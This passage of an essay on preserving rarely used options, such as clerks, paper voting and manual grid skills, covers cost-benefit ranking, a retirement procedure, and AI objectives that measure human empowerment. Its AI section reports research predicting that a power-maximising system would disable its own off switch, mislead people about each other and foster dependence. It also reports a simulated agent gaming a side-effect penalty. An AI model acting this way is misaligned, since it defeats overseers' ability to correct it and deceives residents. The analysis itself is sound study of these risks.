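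Popularity does belong in the formula, through its effect on ΔP. An option that many people use will probably survive without public money, so paying for its upkeep makes little difference. All else being equal, an unpopular option gains more from the same payment and so ranks higher.

A duty-holder can also manipulate the cost. Suppose it neglects training until keeping the grid skill costs 8 units instead of 4. With U back at its original value of 5, the grid's score falls from 1.0 to 0.5. The grid still ranks third, but the country has only 7 units left after paying for paper voting and the third supplier, so it drops the grid skill and keeps the second supplier. To prevent this, the regulator could record the cost when the mandate begins and charge the duty-holder for any increase that its neglect causes.

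The ranking is also only an approximation. Courtois and colleagues explain that the best policy protects some species fully, at most one in part, and the rest not at all. If partly funding an option is useless, the ranking may waste money. With the original figures and a budget of 11, it would still select the first three options, whose total benefit, measured as (D + U) × ΔP, is 8.5. Replacing the third supplier with the second would use the whole budget and raise the total to 9.6. If there are only a few options, the country should compare every combination it can afford.

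### What people could rebuild, and what they need to rebuild it

In 1967 the economist John Krutilla argued that technology can keep increasing the supply of manufactured goods but can't replace a natural wonder once it is gone. Few human skills are as irreplaceable, and even Fogbank's makers eventually made it again. A mandate to keep an option open should depend on whether people could rebuild it in time.

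The regulator can account for this by defining ΔP as the chance that an option would be ready by its deadline with upkeep, minus the chance without it. Suppose officials usually have a year's notice before they need paper voting, and without upkeep would have a 70% chance of restoring it in that time. If upkeep raises the chance to 95%, ΔP is 0.25 instead of 0.6, and the score for paper voting falls from 1.8 to 0.75. A grid failure gives no notice, so the score for the grid skill stays at 1.0.

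It may be impossible to estimate these probabilities. Perry (2013), in *The precautionary principle, uncertainty and the Noah's Ark problem*, argues that when information is this limited, decision-makers should minimise their maximum possible regret. Suppose a long power failure would cost 100 units if nobody could run the grid by hand, and nothing otherwise. A country that dropped the skill to save 4 units could end up 96 units worse off, while one that kept it could lose at most 4. This is a good argument for keeping the skill, but it doesn't account for how likely the failure is. Applied to everything, it would justify paying for any option that might help in some imaginable disaster.

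Perry also concludes that conservation should aim for resilient ecosystems or a diversity of ecological functions, not economic value. A mandate could similarly protect a function, such as being able to count votes without computers, and let the duty-holder replace one method with another that works equally well.

Some options are valuable mainly because others depend on them. Courtois and colleagues extend Weitzman's rule to species that affect one another's survival, and show that accounting for these interactions can reverse the ranking of which species to protect first. If a predator depends on one prey species, protecting the prey may be the best way to save both.

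A small college that can still teach old manual skills might be in the same position as the prey. Suppose it costs 2 units, its own D and U add up to 1, and funding raises its chance of survival by 0.5. By itself it scores 0.25, the lowest of all. But suppose funding it also raises the availability of paper voting by 0.1 and of running the grid by hand by 0.2. With the original values for those options, its score becomes

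(1 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.2) ÷ 2 = 1.35

which would put it second, behind only paper voting.

### Options that only a few people need

An average can hide how much a few people need an option. Suppose 20 of the town's 1,000 residents can't use the automated benefits service and can claim only at the counter. The counter is worth 50 units to each of them and nothing to anyone else. The average is 1 unit per resident, the same as for a minor convenience worth 1 unit to everyone.

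The council could keep any option that is the only one some group can use, whatever its score, and fund it before ranking the rest. It should define the group by circumstances that the duty-holder can't change through persuasion, such as blindness, having no internet connection, or speaking a language that the system handles badly.

### Harmful options

The country shouldn't keep every option that is distinctive and hard to rebuild. Costella's conditions exclude some of the worst options. In her example, being beaten to death is worse than a fulfilling life by every standard Bob has, so having it available adds nothing to what he can express. But most harmful options have some advantage. Leaded petrol was a cheap way to make engines run smoothly, so a driver might well have had a reason to prefer it, but other people breathed the lead. The mandate therefore needs a separate rule for options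 that seriously harm people who didn't choose them.

Sometimes the harmful part of an option can be removed and the rest kept. A town whose clerks used to favour their relatives could keep assessment by hand but have a clerk from another office check each decision.

A less accurate option can still be worth keeping open, even if a duty-holder calls it harmful for that reason alone. Suppose clerks get 8% of claims wrong and the automated system gets 3% wrong. That is a good reason to use the system now, but the ability to use clerks should be kept because they would be the better choice if a fault raised the system's error rate to 20%. If clerks practised on 100 real claims a year, they would make about five more mistakes than the system would, but they could avoid this by practising on copies.

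Some things, such as a stock of a deadly virus, are dangerous even if nobody uses them. The danger of keeping such an option can outweigh its value.

### How to retire an option

Weitzman's formula combines value judgements with factual estimates. An elected body should decide how much weight to give distinctiveness and usefulness, and independent inspectors should estimate costs and chances. The duty-holder will usually know most about the costs, so the inspectors could check its figures by inviting other organisations to bid for the upkeep.

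There also has to be a way to close options, or the budget will fill up with ones that no longer serve any purpose. A procedure that limits the duty-holder's influence might have six steps.

1. Reviews take place on fixed dates, or when the regulator or enough residents ask for one. The duty-holder can't start a review, so it can't choose a moment when demand is low, as British Rail could.
2. The option must have passed its unannounced tests for the previous two years. A duty-holder that has let it decay has to repair it first.
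3. The regulator publishes evidence that doesn't depend on current demand, including what would happen if the replacement failed, who couldn't use it, and how long the option would take to rebuild.
4. A randomly chosen panel of residents tries both the option and its replacement, then makes a recommendation. The duty-holder answers the panel's questions in public and may not raise the review with residents in private.
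5. The elected body votes twice, with an election in between.
6. After the second vote, the town keeps the records, the equipment and a few trained people for another five years in case it has made a mistake.

The money saved by closing an option should go to the upkeep of the others. If the regulator also paid the full cost of each visit, the duty-holder would save nothing by driving users away until an option could close.

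The panel is the weakest part of this procedure, because an AI system that residents talk to every day may already have shaped their views, and they will probably ask it about the counter whatever the rules say. The council could add people from a town that has kept its clerks, if one still exists. It could also require the panel to give reasons based on the regulator's evidence, so that "nobody wants it any more" would not be a sufficient reason.

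The procedure is also slow. If the two votes are four years apart, a country that has rightly decided to stop maintaining its grid skill will spend another 16 units on it before the second vote. That is too long to leave a harmful option available, so the regulator could immediately ban its use and let the two votes decide whether to dismantle it.

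## Can an AI system be given this objective, and how would it behave?

A regulator can fine a company that lets an option lapse. Designers of an AI system could also write the mandate into the system's objective. They would need a formula that measures what people are able to do, regardless of what they currently want. Researchers have proposed several related formulas since 2005, mostly for other purposes.

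### Earlier measures

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined an agent's "empowerment" as the most information its actions could carry about what happens next. If an agent has four actions and each leads to a different result, its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If all four lead to the same result, its empowerment is zero. The agent's wants don't affect this value, because the formula uses whichever pattern of actions would carry the most information, even if the agent is unlikely to follow it. The original measure concerned the agent's own options, but later researchers used it to design AI assistants that increase a human user's empowerment.

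Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to prevent unnecessary damage. Their agent should cross a room without breaking a vase on the way, but still break eggs if its task is to make an omelette. They subtract a multiple of this penalty from its reward for the task:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

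R measures how easily the agent could reach state s, from 1 if it is already there to 0 if it can never get there. The baseline is a situation used for comparison. What anyone currently wants makes no difference, because every state counts equally, including states that nobody would choose.

The agent's behavior depends heavily on the choice of baseline. When Krakovna and colleagues used the agent's starting situation, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. When they used a world in which the agent had never acted, it rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to break. They therefore ask what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, which avoids both problems. With this baseline, the penalty discourages the agent from doing damage but doesn't require it to keep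 things in working order. An agent running the benefits office would receive little or no penalty as the clerks retired and forgot their work, since they would do so whether or not it took its latest action.

Alexander Turner and colleagues built on this work with a measure called attainable utility. It replaces the states with a set of arbitrary goals, so it doesn't depend on present wants either, and it penalises any change in how well the agent could pursue those goals. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that reachability and attainable utility are both "indexical", meaning they measure what the agent itself could attain. An AI system that could train new clerks might therefore lose almost nothing by either measure when the last clerk left, even if residents could no longer get clerks back without its help.

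### Measuring what a person could achieve

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure people's options instead of the agent's. A goal is any condition of the world that a person might want, such as a clerk having decided her claim. Her capability C for a goal is 1 if the condition already holds. If it doesn't,

C(now) = γ × expected C(one step later)

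where γ is slightly below 1. C is therefore the chance that she would reach the goal if she pursued it, reduced for any delay. Her power, in bits, is

power = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …)

with one term for every goal she might have. Heitzig and Potham prove that power must take this form, with ζ above 1, if it is to meet seven conditions. For example, adding a goal she can't reach must make no difference, and her power over two unrelated matters must add up. They suggest setting ζ at 2. The formula for C has weaker support, because their conditions allow several forms and they chose the simplest.

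Suppose a resident might want either the automated system or a clerk to decide her claim. Ignoring delay, her power is as follows.

| Situation | C, automated system | C, clerk | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both services work | 1 | 1 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Someone persuades her never to want a clerk | 1 | 1 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| The clerks' skills fade until half of attempts succeed | 1 | 0.5 | log₂ 1.25 ≈ 0.32 bits |
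| The counter closes | 1 | 0 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

Persuasion changes nothing because C describes what would happen if she pursued the goal, and the system has no information about her actual goals and does not estimate them. She loses two-thirds of a bit when her skills fade because setting ζ at 2 favours reliable options.

To calculate C, the system needs a model of what a person with a given goal would do, including her mistakes, her habits and what she expects of others. If residents who needed a clerk didn't know about the counter or were too frightened to approach it, their C would be low under an accurate model. C can therefore reflect whether people know about an option and are willing to use it, as well as whether they would succeed. It accounts for cost less well, because a decision that uses up a resident's savings counts as a full success unless the designers make keeping her savings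 part of the goal.

The designers also have to decide which goals to list. If they list ten versions of a web form as ten goals and the clerk as an eleventh, closing the counter reduces power from 3.46 bits to 3.32, a loss of 0.14 bits instead of the 1 bit lost when the form is listed as a single goal. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that dividing some goals more finely than others distorts the measure. They offer a version in which every possible state of the world is a goal, but its result would depend on how finely the system's model divides the world.

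One suggested compromise with assistants that learn what a user wants is to weight each goal by how likely she is to have it. This would bring back the incentive to suppress demand. If two goals have weights of 0.5 each, closing the counter reduces the measure of her options by a full bit. If the system first persuades her to favor the goal that doesn't need the counter, so that the weights become 0.95 and 0.05, closing it reduces the measure by only 0.07 bits.

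### Combining people

For a whole population, Heitzig and Potham combine each person's power I as

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

The larger ξ is, the more the formula protects whoever has the least power. Suppose ξ is 1 and every resident has 1 bit. If closing the counter leaves one resident with no choice, her term rises from 0.5 to 1. Giving one other resident more power can't make up for this, because that resident's term starts at 0.5 and always stays above 0. But if the closure pays for something that gives three other residents a second bit each, their terms fall by 0.75 in total, and the system should close the counter. To rule out every such trade in a town of 1,000 people, ξ would have to be about 10. The system's decisions would then depend almost entirely on the residents with the least power.

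The system adds up these results over the future, giving less weight to later years and extra weight to bad outcomes. It usually chooses the actions that raise the total most, but with some randomness. Heitzig and Potham include the randomness partly because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a system that maximised it fully might sacrifice them.

### Predicted behaviour

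Heitzig and Potham derive some of the system's likely behaviour from very small models and only conjecture the rest.

| Predicted behaviour | Support |
|---|---|
| Limits how many choices it offers | Derived for one person who makes random mistakes |
| Asks for confirmation | Derived for one person and a system that ignores the future, with numerical solutions |
| Makes binding promises | Proved for one perfectly rational person |
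| Allows a pause but prevents its own destruction | Derived for one person with fixed chances of pressing each button, partly by simulation |
| Misleads people about each other | Conjecture |
| Follows social norms and divides resources fairly evenly | Conjecture |

The system asks for confirmation because people make mistakes. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and γ is 0.99, obeying at once gives her a capability of 0.89. Asking once raises it to 0.96, and asking again adds more delay than it is worth. The system also has a reason to delay irreversible actions, because she keeps the choice while it waits. It eventually obeys, because otherwise she couldn't reach the goal.

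Because people sometimes pick the wrong option, the system would also limit how many it offers. The best number of choices is about (e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. With β at 3 and ζ at 2, the system would offer about 19 choices, worth 2.4 bits. A hundred choices would be worth only 1.5 bits, because she would find the right one just 17% of the time. Under this formula, the system has no reason to keep the clerk on the list when it removes other choices. A mandate could let the system shorten the first screen residents see, but require it to keep the clerk available and easy to find.

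The system's treatment of its own off switch is a more serious problem. In a simulation where a person had 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it, the system left its pause button working only if it expected her to press it less than about one time in 11. It disabled the button that would destroy it unless she was very unlikely to use it, because destruction would end its help permanently rather than for a while. A more useful system has a stronger reason to stop people from getting rid of it.

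For a town, getting rid of the system may be the most important option. The measure counts that option as only one among many, so the loss of the system's help can outweigh it. The designers could take the off switch out of the system's control, or use utility indifference to remove its reason to interfere with the switch. They should also keep the system from estimating the chance of a pause from people's behaviour. Otherwise it would gain by persuading people not to pause it, which is a form of demand suppression.

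The prediction about promises is more encouraging. The system has a reason to commit itself, because people can plan better if they know what it will do. If it made a promise it couldn't break to bring back the clerks within 30 days, the council would depend less on its goodwill.

But the system may also deceive people. Suppose again that the council will bring back the clerks if 400 residents move their claims together, and that each will move only if she thinks the chance of enough others moving is above 30%. If the true chance is 20%, the system could make the reversal possible by telling everyone it is 60%. Heitzig and Potham expect that the system might mislead people in situations like this. They suggest penalizing any gap between what people believe about each other and what the system predicts.

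### Capability that depends on the system

The system calculates each person's capability with its own help included. Suppose the clerks always succeed while the system assists them, but only one time in ten without it. The resident in the earlier example has 1 bit of power while the system runs and 0.01 bits if it stops. As long as the system predicts that it will keep running, the objective gives it no reason to train the clerks to work alone.

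Heitzig and Potham's remedy is to have the system plan as if, at every step, there is some chance that it will stop acting, temporarily or for good. Suppose that training the clerks to work alone takes time away from residents, leaving each resident with 0.9 bits instead of 1, but that residents keep the 0.9 bits if the system fails. The table gives the average over ten years, a simpler calculation than Heitzig and Potham's.

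| Assumed chance of permanent failure each year | Clerks depend on the system | Clerks can work alone | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 bits | 0.90 bits | Let them depend on it |
| 1% | 0.95 bits | 0.90 bits | Let them depend on it |
| 5% | 0.77 bits | 0.90 bits | Train them |

The assumed failure rate therefore determines how much upkeep the system does. If the system is reliable, the designers' true estimate may be too low to justify any training, so they would have to assume a higher rate than they expect. Heitzig and Potham recommend a failure rate higher than the rate at which the system discounts the future.

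In a stronger version, the system plans for the possibility that it will become corrupted and try to minimise people's power. This resembles Pettit's requirement that an option stay open even if whoever controls it becomes hostile. Heitzig and Potham offer no proof or experiment for either version.

The approach also depends on an accurate model of the world and of human behaviour. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model, which would lead the system to overestimate people's power. The regulator could check for this with an unannounced test at the counter, comparing the clerks' success rate with the system's estimate.

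### Experiments with related objectives

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tried an earlier version of their objective in a small simulated world. A locked door separated a person from the square she wanted to reach, and the system didn't know which square that was. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This gave her a new option, but the experiment did not require the system to maintain an option that nobody was using.

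In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied a form of empowerment to language models that help people write code. They trained the assistant to complete text only as far as a second model could predict it, so that it would write the routine parts and stop where the programmer had a decision to make. In tests with a simulated programmer, this raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

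In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained one whose suggestions were about twice as long. It made fewer suggestions, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% of the untrained assistant's. Ellis and colleagues measured how people worked with the assistant but did not test what they could do after losing it. Beginners also practise on routine code, so an assistant that takes it over could contribute to never-skilling.

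An assistant that empowers its user may take options away from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant, its user and a bystander in a small grid with movable boxes. They tested one assistant that tried to increase the user's empowerment and another that tried to infer the user's goal and help with it. For each, they counted how often the bystander had less influence over later events than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 random layouts.

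| What the assistant could do | Empowerment objective | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant blocked the bystander's way. In others the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant didn't move the box because that would not help the user. Similarly, if the system serves only the majority of residents, who don't need the benefits counter, it could block access for the few who do, or leave it blocked.

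Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that added the bystander's empowerment to the user's. Among 106 layouts in which the original objective had harmed the bystander, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. Heitzig and Potham's formula also counts everyone, so the user may reach fewer goals with it too.

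Another reason not to rely on these results for unwanted options is that both studies start from "effective empowerment", which uses the person's actual pattern of behaviour instead of the most informative one. Someone who is equally likely to choose either of two open options has 1 bit of effective empowerment. Someone who chooses the first nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and someone who never chooses the second has none. An assistant with this objective therefore has a reason to keep people undecided, and it gains nothing by keeping open an option that nobody chooses.

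### How ordinary chatbots behave

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 chat models on six behaviours that support people's ability to shape their own future. One language model wrote 500 simulated requests for each behaviour, and another scored the answers. Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for not manipulating people's values.

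The test of whether models encourage learning is the most relevant to know-how. A simulated user asks for guidance on a problem but asks not to be told the answer. The average score was 34%. The typical model explained the method and then gave the answer anyway, so models often failed to protect a skill even when the user asked them to.

In the test of value manipulation, the user cares about something unusual, such as palindromes, and must weigh it against an ordinary benefit, such as money. A model loses points for steering the user towards the ordinary benefit. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on this test, at 25%.

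Scores can also fall from one model generation to the next. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on discouraging users from treating them as partners or close friends, but Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. A regulator would have to repeat such tests whenever a supplier updated its model. The newest models in the study were GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, so the scores may not apply to current models. Each test was a single exchange, and none examined whether an alternative to the AI stayed usable. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to train models to raise these scores.

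### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. It now has five main values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Because the value concerns what people can do as well as what they want, it could cover a skill that a user no longer cares about.

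OpenAI's Model Spec is founded on faithfulness to human intent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. If nobody in town wants a clerk, no user's intention gives the model a reason to keep one available. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that OpenAI's models should not autonomously pursue the goal of benefiting humanity, and gives human autonomy as the reason. A model that followed this would not start maintaining a town's unused options unless somebody gave it the task. That restraint is sensible, since elected bodies should decide which options are worth the money.

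The Spec more directly protects people's ability to correct the AI. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version includes explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. Heitzig and Potham's system might remove this option by disabling its own off switch.

Other options have weaker protection. Infobae also reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that this principle used to rank higher and that users can now override it. A user who will never need a clerk could therefore tell a model to ignore side effects that make clerks harder for others to reach, although the Spec's rules on harm might still apply. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult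 cases. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

The Spec does let developers direct their own applications within OpenAI's limits, so a town that built its benefits service on an OpenAI model could instruct the model to tell residents about the counter and never discourage them from going there. The town would still have to pay the clerks and keep them in practice.
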